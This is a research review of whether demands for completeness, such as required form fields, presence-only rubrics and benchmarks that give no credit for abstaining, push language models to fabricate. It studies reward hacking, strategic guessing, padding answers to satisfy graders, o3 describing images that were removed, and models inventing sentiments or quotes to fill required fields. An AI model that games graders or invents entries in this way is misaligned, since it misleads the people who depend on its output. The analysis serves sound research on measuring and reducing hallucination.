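# Does pressure to cover everything push models to fabricate?

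## What counts as fabricating to fill a gap?

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, using patterns from a very large body of earlier writing. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents, fill in records and draft long reports. The models sometimes produce false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent tone as their correct ones. One suspected cause is pressure to be complete. Users ask for every field and every item, and developers often train models on scores that rise when an answer leaves less out. Whether this pressure leads models to fabricate depends partly on what counts as fabrication, and researchers use these terms loosely.

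Suppose an archivist gives a model a newspaper article about the opening of a footbridge and asks it to complete a ten-field form from the article and general knowledge. The model can fill six fields reliably, because the article gives the bridge's name, location, length, cost, opening date and designer. It has no reliable answer for the other four. The designer's year of birth and first employer are on record somewhere, but the model has not learned them. The article does not include the residents' reaction to the bridge or the mayor's words at the ceremony.

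In a cautious version of the form, the model fills in six fields and writes "not known" in the other four. In a full version, it fills those four with 1931 as the designer's birth year, an engineering firm in a nearby city, "broadly positive", and a sentence about civic pride in quotation marks. These four entries are fabrications, meaning specific statements presented as fact for which the model had no basis in its sources or its knowledge. Some researchers prefer the word "confabulation". The birth year is still a fabrication even if the designer really was born in 1931. Hallucination is a broader term for plausible output that is false or unsupported, and it includes honest errors. For example, a model that misreads the cost of the bridge in a blurred scan has hallucinated the figure but not fabricated it.

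Precision is the share of an answer's statements that are correct. It is six out of six on the cautious form and, if all four guesses are wrong, six out of ten on the full one. Coverage, or recall, is the share of the wanted items that an answer contains, and the score depends on how the checker counts. Both forms contain six correct items, but a checker who only looks for an entry in each box will score the cautious form at 60% and the full one at 100%. The answer rate, which some papers also call coverage, is the share of questions a model attempts.

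Abstention means declining to answer a question or leaving a field empty, with or without a reason. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as refusing "to answer definitively", which leaves room for a hedged reply. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a well-calibrated weather forecaster, whose forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are followed by rain about 70% of the time. A calibrated model might correctly assign 1931 a one-in-ten chance and then enter 1931 in the form with no hedge. That entry is still a fabrication, and the model's calibration helps the archivist only if the model includes its doubt in the form.

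A statement is grounded if it rests on the supplied documents or, where there are none, on reliable knowledge. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address contradicts the passage but is right about the world, so whether the reply counts as a hallucination depends on which reference the tester chose. They argue that a claim is true, false or unknown relative to a stated reference.

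The mayor's invented sentence fits awkwardly into that scheme. Nothing in the article contradicts it, so its status is "unknown", and Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations. They also separate out "incentive or reward errors", where training or the prompt pushes an uncertain model towards a confident-sounding answer. This boundary makes sense for testing a model's picture of the world, but it would leave out much of the behaviour people blame on demands for completeness.

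In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major venues from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. If a scorer counts "not known" and a made-up "1931" as the same kind of failure, the score can't show whether a model fabricated an answer or admitted it didn't have one.

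### Two kinds of gap

The designer has a year of birth, but the model does not know it. Gaps like this are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A web search or a better model might supply the year. Neither could supply the mayor's words, because the article is the only source and does not contain them, so the honest entry there is a blank.

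Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built separate tests along roughly these lines in *HalluLens*. One asks short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, so an ideal model should answer. Another asks about things that do not exist, which an ideal model should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* is broader, with 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information.

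The two gaps also differ in what a tester can conclude from them. If the sources contain nothing, the tester knows in advance that any specific entry is invented. With the year of birth, the tester has to find out whether the model had the fact but made a mistake. Kim and colleagues propose asking the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible. They call the error a confabulation only if every wording produces a confident wrong answer, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Because another wording might still have worked, they treat the rate of such errors as an upper bound on missing knowledge.

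*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of pulling data out of PDF documents, classifies errors in a way that is useful for forms. Leaving out a value that the document contains is an omission, copying it wrongly is an accuracy error, and supplying a value when the document has none is a hallucination. In practice, fabrication to fill a gap shows up in this last category. The paper also distinguishes a field that the model explicitly marks as empty from one that is missing from the output. The difference matters because a missing field might only mean that the model skipped a line.

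### Three results that all get called "more hallucination"

Suppose the archivist now asks for a written history of the footbridge, then a longer one. The longer history may contain more false statements because it contains more statements. It may contain a higher share of false statements, perhaps because the model has used up the facts it knows well. Or it may contain invented material where there is no evidence, such as the mayor's speech. The figures below are made up to show how one of these can increase without the others. Each history could mention four matters on which no evidence exists.

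| Version | Statements | False | Share false | Evidence gaps filled with invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0 of 4 |
| Longer, equally accurate | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0 of 4 |
| Longer, with shakier facts | 60 | 9 | 15% | 0 of 4 |
| Longer, with the gaps filled | 64 | 7 | 11% | 4 of 4 |

In the second row, the number of errors triples, but the answer is no less reliable per sentence. Precision is a poor substitute for the last column, which has its own denominator. If a form has a hundred fields and two are unanswerable, a model that fills in the other 98 correctly and invents entries for those two has a precision of 98%, even though it fabricated at every opportunity.

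Developers often also report the share of answers with at least one error, which rises with length even if the error rate per statement stays the same. If each statement has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer of 20 statements has a 64% chance of containing an error, and an answer of 60 has a 95% chance.

The choice of measure can also change how real models rank on accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with that model, compares several models on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. In its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of the claims made by o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, were wrong, against 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. But 22.0% of o3's answers contained a major error, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The o3 answers also contained more correct claims, 7.7 on average against 6.8, which implies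 about 1.1 false claims per answer against 1.0. These gaps are small, and the two models are quite different.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for its predecessor o1. OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more right ones and more wrong ones. That is probably true, but it doesn't fully explain the results. If both rates are shares of all questions, as the totals suggest, o3 attempted 92% of them and o1 attempted 63%, and the share of attempts that were wrong also rose, from about 25% to 36%. For every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

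Neither comparison isolates invention without evidence, but a cruder test in the GPT-5 card does. OpenAI removed all the images from a benchmark of questions about images. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model did or reasoned. An answer that describes a missing image is also plainly fabricated.

### Where the pressure acts

The archivist can demand completeness in the request by setting a minimum length or telling the model to leave nothing blank. A form can also impose it through required fields, which must hold a value before the software accepts the record. Some forms permit an escape value, such as null or "insufficient evidence", so the model doesn't have to invent an answer. Experiments with required fields have found high rates of fabrication, but whoever designs the form can quickly change it.

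The effects of training pressure persist across every later request. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer with high rewards more likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever earned reward, including behavior nobody meant to reward. In a training study, the base model is the model before the reinforcement learning being tested.

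A program can assign the reward for a sum by comparing the result with the known solution. Reports and medical answers seldom have a single solution, so developers use a grader, either a person or another language model, to decide whether the answer meets certain criteria. The criteria often come as a rubric, a checklist of weighted items written for one prompt. A rubric for the footbridge record might give a point for stating the designer's year of birth and a point for describing the residents' reaction. These are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. Other criteria reward avoiding an error, for instance "does not attribute words to the mayor that are not in the article".

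If the list contains only ten presence criteria and the grader cannot check the entries, the cautious form earns six points and the full form earns ten, so training on that reward would favour the full form. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward goes up while the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse. The GPT-5 card says models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

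A model can also earn the same points less dishonestly, by writing longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive rubric criteria on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and that developers can raise scores this way without making the answers more useful. OpenAI therefore deducts points for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. This corrects a test score, and the extra text in a longer answer need not be fabricated. A training reward with the same kind of checklist and no such correction would have the same weakness.

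Test scores can also shape models more slowly. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use benchmark results to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and that most popular benchmarks give no credit for an honest "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average.

### What would show cause

Models fabricate even when no one demands completeness. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, with no form to fill in and no minimum length, and got three different expansions, all wrong. An invented entry on the archivist's form is therefore weak evidence that the form caused the fabrication, since the model might have written the same thing in reply to a casual question.

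To test whether the request causes the fabrication, one keeps the model, input and question the same and changes only the demand, with enough repetitions to smooth out chance variation. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) does this with inputs that make the question unanswerable, such as a social media post that shows 12,400 likes and a reply count but none of the replies' text. The model has to describe the reaction in free prose, in a structured form with an escape value, or in a structured form with required fields and no escape value. Moving from prose to the form without an escape value changes both the format and the chance to abstain, and the form with an escape value helps separate their effects. *PhantomFill* also includes posts with real replies, so that a model that always abstains is not counted as honest.

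The equivalent for training is to train one base model twice, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, changing only the reward. One run might reward coverage alone, while the other also deducts points for unsupported statements. Comparing a model before and after a single run is weaker evidence, because the training may have changed the length and style of its answers, or its willingness to answer, for other reasons. Comparing two released products is weaker still. OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks, and its rate of deceptive responses on the missing-image test was 9%, against o3's 87%. The reward probably explains much of that drop, but the two models differ in too many other ways to say how much.

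Even a well-controlled pair of runs can mislead if the researchers only count errors. A reward for coverage will tend to make answers longer, and longer answers contain more false statements at the same level of accuracy. Measuring the share of statements that are false corrects for length. To measure invention itself, the researchers need questions like the one about the mayor's speech, where the sources don't contain the answer and any specific answer shows that the model made it up.

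## When does scoring make a made-up answer worth giving?

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a blank, and takes away L points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right scores an average of p − L(1 − p) points if it answers and 0 if it leaves a blank. Answering therefore raises its expected score whenever p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

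*Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the old American SAT exam as an example. Before 2016, a wrong answer to a five-option question lost the student a quarter of a point, so guessing broke even at a 20% chance of being right. A blind guess had exactly that chance, so it gained nothing on average. A student who could rule out even one option would score higher on average by guessing.

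When wrong answers carry no penalty, the break-even point is zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about research by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. More generally, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

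The proof assumes that the grader would accept at least one specific answer. The archivist's question about the designer's year of birth meets that condition. The question about the mayor's words does not, if the grader compares the entry with an article that contains no such words. An invented quotation then scores zero, the same as a blank, so scoring on accuracy alone neither rewards nor penalizes inventing one.

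A grader that checks only for presence would give the invented quotation a full point. Most real graders catch some false entries and miss others. If a grader accepts a share a of false entries and deducts L points for each one it catches, an entry that is certainly false earns a − L(1 − a) points on average. That is positive when a is greater than L/(1 + L), the same threshold as before, now applied to the grader's mistakes. With a penalty of 1, inventing an entry raises the expected score if the grader misses more than half of false entries. With no penalty, it raises the expected score if the grader misses any.

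### Ten fields under four scores

The table assumes that all ten fields on the archivist's form have true answers, which the checker knows. The model is 95% likely to be right on each of six fields. The table shows the expected result if the model leaves the other four blank, and if it fills them with entries of varying quality.

| Score | Four left blank | Filled, no chance of being right | Filled, 10% likely | Filled, 40% likely |
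|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence (1 point per filled box) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plain accuracy | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Accuracy with an error penalty of 1 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

If four guesses are each 10% likely to be right, plain accuracy gives them an average of 0.4 points in total, on top of 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 points for the six good fields. Guessing therefore scores slightly higher than leaving the four fields blank. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guesses instead lose 3.2 points on average. In training, the presence score would probably encourage guessing more strongly than plain accuracy, because it rewards every filled box, while a 10% guess earns an accuracy point only one time in ten.

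F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Researchers often use it for tasks such as extracting facts from documents, because it seems to discourage both padding and omission. If an answer makes S statements, T of them are correct, and a complete answer has W items, then F1 = 2T/(S + W). Leaving the four fields blank gives 2 × 5.7/(6 + 10), or about 0.71. Filling them with guesses that each have a 10% chance of being right gives 2 × 6.1/(10 + 10), or 0.61, so leaving them blank scores higher here.

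Adding one more claim with a chance p of being right changes the expected F1 to 2(T + p)/(S + W + 1). This is higher than the old score only when p is greater than T/(S + W), or half the current F1. On the archivist's form that threshold is about 36%, so adding a 10% guess lowers the expected score, but adding a 40% guess raises it, even though that guess is more likely to be wrong than right. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%.

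Classifiers are programs that decide which labels apply to an item. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities maximises F1 by applying every label whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. The threshold is therefore lower when the rest of the answer is worse, which gives a model that knows less more incentive to pad. By this rule, a model whose answer has an F1 of 0.9 should add a claim only if it is at least 45% likely to be right, while a model at 0.2 gains from adding any claim that is more than 10% likely to be right.

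Lipton and colleagues show that if a classifier has no idea which labels are right and gives them all the same probability, it maximises F1 by applying every label, however rare the correct ones are. Their example is tagging biomedical articles from a list of 26,853 terms. If the classifier has lost the evidence it needs to recognise the rare terms, it maximises the average F1 across terms by applying those terms frequently. The researchers call this behaviour "far from desirable". Their paper predates large language models, but the same arithmetic applies to a model choosing which claims to put in a report, and some developers now build training rewards from precision and recall.

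### Why models have gaps to guess at

These incentives matter only if models are often unsure, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, guarantees that they will be. They start with the simpler task of sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this by treating a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above some cutoff. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes, minus two corrections. One correction is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The other is small when the model is well calibrated, which pretraining encourages.

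Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and seldom makes spelling mistakes. But a model that has never read a person's birthday can't tell the true date from any other, however good its training text is, because birthdays follow no pattern.

The share of birthday facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many are missing, by a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the observations in a sample are things seen exactly once, the next observation has roughly a 20% chance of being something new. So if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, roughly a fifth of the birthdays the model will need later are probably missing from that text. The errors come mostly from the people whose birthdays are missing. A model could in principle memorise the birthdays that appear once.

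Kalai and colleagues give the full proof in a supplement. It relies on the fact that if a person's birthday never appeared in training, the true date could be picked after training without changing the model. The proof also subtracts an allowance for chance from the minimum error rate, and this allowance shrinks as the training set grows. For a perfectly calibrated model and a one-off rate of 20%, the guaranteed error rate is at least about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

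The result applies only to models that closely imitate the training text, including how often that text admits ignorance. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would predict text poorly. Later training can move a model towards abstaining, which is why OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable. The theory also fits some kinds of fabrication better than others. Authors, libraries and journals tend to mention a published paper many times, so references should have a low one-off rate, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may be bad at storing these references.

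### What popular benchmarks reward

Later training has not taught models to abstain as thoroughly as it could. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. They looked at ten evaluations from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine of them mark answers, or parts of answers, as right or wrong and give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions.

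The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. It is also the closest of the ten to report writing. A reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and "I don't know" would probably fall there. A "fair" reply gets 5 or 6, and may contain faults such as hallucinations or missing key information. A reply with an invented detail can therefore score the same as one that leaves the detail out, and both can score higher than "I don't know".

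Humanity's Last Exam also reports each model's calibration, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect calibration score. They also note that language-model graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

OpenAI shows how an accuracy ranking can hide guessing, using two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

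| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's. For every hundred questions, it attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Deducting a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the ranking. OpenAI attributes the pattern to strategic guessing, which is plausible, but gpt-5-thinking-mini is the newer model and may differ in what it knows as well as in how readily it guesses.

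### Stating the penalty in the question

Testers have long known that deducting points for errors can discourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks in this way and stating the penalty in each question. The proposal first appeared in the preprint of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a given level. The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a confidence level of 75%; its own formula gives 3.

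The 2026 version mostly describes the same rule as a reward for abstaining. A correct answer scores 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention, for example, 0.75, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. If the scores are rescaled so that an abstention scores 0 and a correct answer still scores 1, an error loses 3 points, so the incentives are the same. Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that includes its scoring rule.

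They want the question to state the penalty because no single penalty suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym, for example, does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily will win under lenient scoring and a cautious one under strict scoring, because neither can adapt its answers to the penalty. If the question states the penalty, a model can adjust how readily it guesses, and the same model could come first at every level.

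Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change what developers adopt by giving all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores per question without and with the check.

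| Model | Accuracy, penalty not stated | Score at penalty 1, not stated | Score at penalty 0, stated | Score at penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

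The check cut GPT-5's error rate, which is its accuracy minus its score at penalty 1, from about 44% of questions to about 14%. It also lowered the model's accuracy by seven points, as the first column shows, so a developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would have left the check out. When the question stated the penalty, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero.

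The zero-penalty result is weaker than it looks because Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure for that test. They told the model never to abstain, so they used the check to pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points shows that a second attempt helps slightly, which has little to do with abstaining.

They also tested penalties of 3 and 9. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both levels, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A model that judged its chances accurately and followed the rule should average at least zero, because it could always abstain. The models either were overconfident or did not act on the stated penalty, and the scores alone can't show which.

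A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to showing what pressure to answer does. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions twice, first on their own and then with the scoring stated and an instruction to make its best guess. With the first prompt, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. With the second, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and left 1.5% unanswered. The second prompt produced about 62 more answers per hundred questions, and about 6 more right answers. The extra answers were therefore about as reliable as the 10% guesses on the archivist's form.

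The model and the questions stayed the same, so the instruction almost certainly caused the change. It raised both the number of wrong answers and their share of attempted answers, which went from 57% to 78%. Whoever writes that instruction knows to expect guesses. But a form with required fields can impose the same demand with nothing to show its readers that some entries are guesses.

### Where the argument is open to dispute

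Kalai and colleagues treat each whole response as either right or wrong, which suits long answers poorly. In the preprint, they suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, but acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Whether guessing helps on the archivist's form would then depend on how the grader treats blanks. If a form passes when it contains no false entry, one with six careful entries and four blanks passes about 74% of the time, and filling the blanks with 10% guesses brings that close to zero. If a form passes only when all ten entries are correct, leaving blanks guarantees failure, while guessing gives a tiny chance of passing. The incentive to pad a long answer comes from counting omissions as failures or giving credit item by item, neither of which is part of the paper's main proof.

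The argument also shows only that guessing raises scores, not that models have learned to guess for that reason. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed route is indirect, through the choices developers make to raise benchmark scores. In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical". The published version added the SimpleQA experiment, which trained no models. Separate tests are needed to show whether training can make models obey a stated penalty.

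*Paper close reading*, which covers only the preprint's abstract and introduction, asks why leading companies' models hallucinate less than they used to even as their benchmark scores keep rising. In its tests of newer models on the preprint's question about Adam Kalai's birthday, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they didn't know. DeepSeek's default model invented a date three times in a row, but admitted ignorance when the prompt offered that option. Kalai and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. So accuracy leaderboards can't be the only influence. Developers can reward honesty in training regardless of how a public benchmark scores it, as OpenAI did with impossible tasks for gpt-5-thinking.

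The same post suggests that models also fabricate because graders who don't know the answer may reward a plausible falsehood. The main proof leaves this out because it assumes the grader marks correctly. Mistaken grading may be the larger problem for long reports, where checking every claim takes a lot of work.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has to produce some continuation and can't detect when it has no facts to draw on. In their view, a model learns to produce "I don't know" in certain contexts like any other phrase, and rewarding that answer can't teach the model when it is warranted. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured set of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They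 report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable. But the results for GPT-5-mini are evidence against the stronger claim that models have no internal basis for deciding when to abstain. When the model was free to abstain, about 43% of its answers were right. The extra answers it gave when told to answer were right only about 9% of the time. It could not have separated the questions so well without some signal of what it knew. An external checker is still useful, but someone has to compile the relevant facts first. The 2026 paper does not cite the rebuttal, though it restates the opposing view that hallucination is not "an inherent LLM deficiency".

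Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two empirically. Naboulsi tried to do so by comparing questions whose true sources are obscure with questions that have no true source. A model is unlikely to know the answer to either kind, but an honest answer would differ between them. Models with later training fabricated far more citations overall than base models, but the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

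## Do required fields make models invent entries?

Researchers can change a form far more easily than a training reward, so they have tested the effect of forms directly. In *PhantomFill*, Usman gave thirteen models social media posts with the replies missing and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form with an escape value, and in a form with required fields and no escape value. The forms used JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs, and each came with a schema specifying the fields and the values they accept. The form without an escape value asked for a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

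A program scored the forms by checking whether the unanswerable fields held concrete values. A language model scored the prose, and a second model from another family agreed with it 93% of the time. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model fabricated something. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between the required form and prose.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape value | Form with required fields | Required form minus prose |
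|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 | +35 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | +5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | +8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 | +12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 | −55 |
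| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 | +13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | +98 |

The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5. It fabricated once in 40 prose trials, never in the form with an escape value, and every time in the required form, which had no honest entry to choose. In one required form, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Both forms used JSON, so the format alone can't explain the increase.

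Usman emphasises that required fields drove fabrication to 100% in ten of the thirteen models, but nine of those ten already fabricated in 91% of prose trials on average. These nine are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. The required form raised the rate by 35 points for Gemma 4 e4B and about 18 for Mistral 7B. For the other seven, the rate rose by 12 points or less, and three of them had already fabricated in every prose trial. With 40 trials, a measured rate of 88% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 74% to 95%, so some of the smaller rises could be due to chance.

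The Claude models don't fit the headline either. Haiku's fabrication rate fell from 55% in prose to 0% with the required form because it refused the form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill the fields honestly. Sonnet fabricated at about the same rate in every format. Opus never fabricated in prose, but with the required form it fabricated in 13% of 53 trials and refused in 39. Usman attributes these differences to training, since the smallest of the three models refused the form every time. That seems plausible, but Usman trained no models and so could not test it.

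With the required form, a model could only invent an entry or break the format. A rate of 100% therefore shows that the model complied with the form, but not that it believed its entry.

The study also has more ordinary limitations. Usman worked alone and generated the posts from templates, so the 40 trials in a cell vary less than 40 real posts would. The closed models ran through their companies' command-line tools, which may add instructions that users can't see. Usman says any such instructions would have made the effect look smaller, but did not test this. The results may not hold for the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

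### Which entries models invent

Usman repeated the test with 20 support tickets. Each listed details such as the length of the customer's call, but nobody had transcribed the call itself. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of trials in prose, 0% with an escape value and 100% with required fields. The results for each field show where the 100% came from:

| Required field | Type | GPT-5.5 fabricated |
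|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the free-text field, GPT-5.5 wrote disclaimers such as "no quote available". The closed list didn't allow disclaimers, so the model inferred "frustrated" from the ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts. A support manager might well make the same guess, but the form records it as something the customer expressed.

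This pattern suggests that if the archivist's form offered a menu of "positive", "mixed" and "negative" for the residents' reaction, a model would be more likely to invent that entry than the mayor's words. Usman proposes an automatic check that flags every required closed list without an escape value. The check would catch the GPT-5.5 problem, and adding an escape value would fix it. For most of the open models, though, adding one would have changed little.

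None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format. Haiku and Sonnet declined to fill in the required form every time and replied in prose instead. Opus returned valid JSON with its own fields, including a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the ticket did include the transcript, these three models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly in all 20 trials, so general caution does not explain the refusals.

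Sonnet invented a crowd's opinion in at least 90% of trials but never a customer's, a difference that is hard to explain. Usman suggests that safety training may treat attributing invented words to one person as more harmful than describing a crowd, or that the demand for an exact quote made the fabrication more obvious. If only the form asked for a quote, the second explanation can't fully account for the difference, because Sonnet showed the same contrast when writing prose.

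### When software enforces the form

A model that is asked for JSON but not forced to produce it can still reply in prose, as Haiku did. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking any next piece of text that would break the schema. Usman ran five open models this way, and they fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one.

In 40 trials each, the five models never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two of them used it 12 times in all for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Typically, a model that did so called the sentiment positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody had written, and then entered "insufficient evidence" for controversy. Usman concludes that the models don't use the escape value where it would mean giving up an answer. A simpler reading is that these models would probably have described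 the crowd in any format, since they had already fabricated in 82% to 100% of prose trials. GPT-5.5, which used the escape value reliably when it had the choice, was not in this test.

Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, where models answered in prose, this instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models still fabricated every time. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by entering null everywhere, and Opus resisted fabricating with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, so a model that fabricated in all ten could have a true rate as low as about 72%, but even that rate would mean the instruction did not work reliably. It may have failed because the required form had no obvious place to say that reaction data was missing.

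### Forms and real documents

Usman's inputs were artificial and contained nothing a model could copy into the empty fields. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) used 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and passages from novels. They asked eight open-weight models to list items such as the requests in an email, and varied the minimum number of entries. There was nothing to list in 105 of the documents. The table shows how often the models listed something anyway.

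| Form | Lists with at least one entry |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% |
| Minimum of one, stated in the schema | 42.3% |
| Minimum of one, enforced by the software | 82.4% |
| Enforced minimum of one, with "N/A" permitted | 30.0% |

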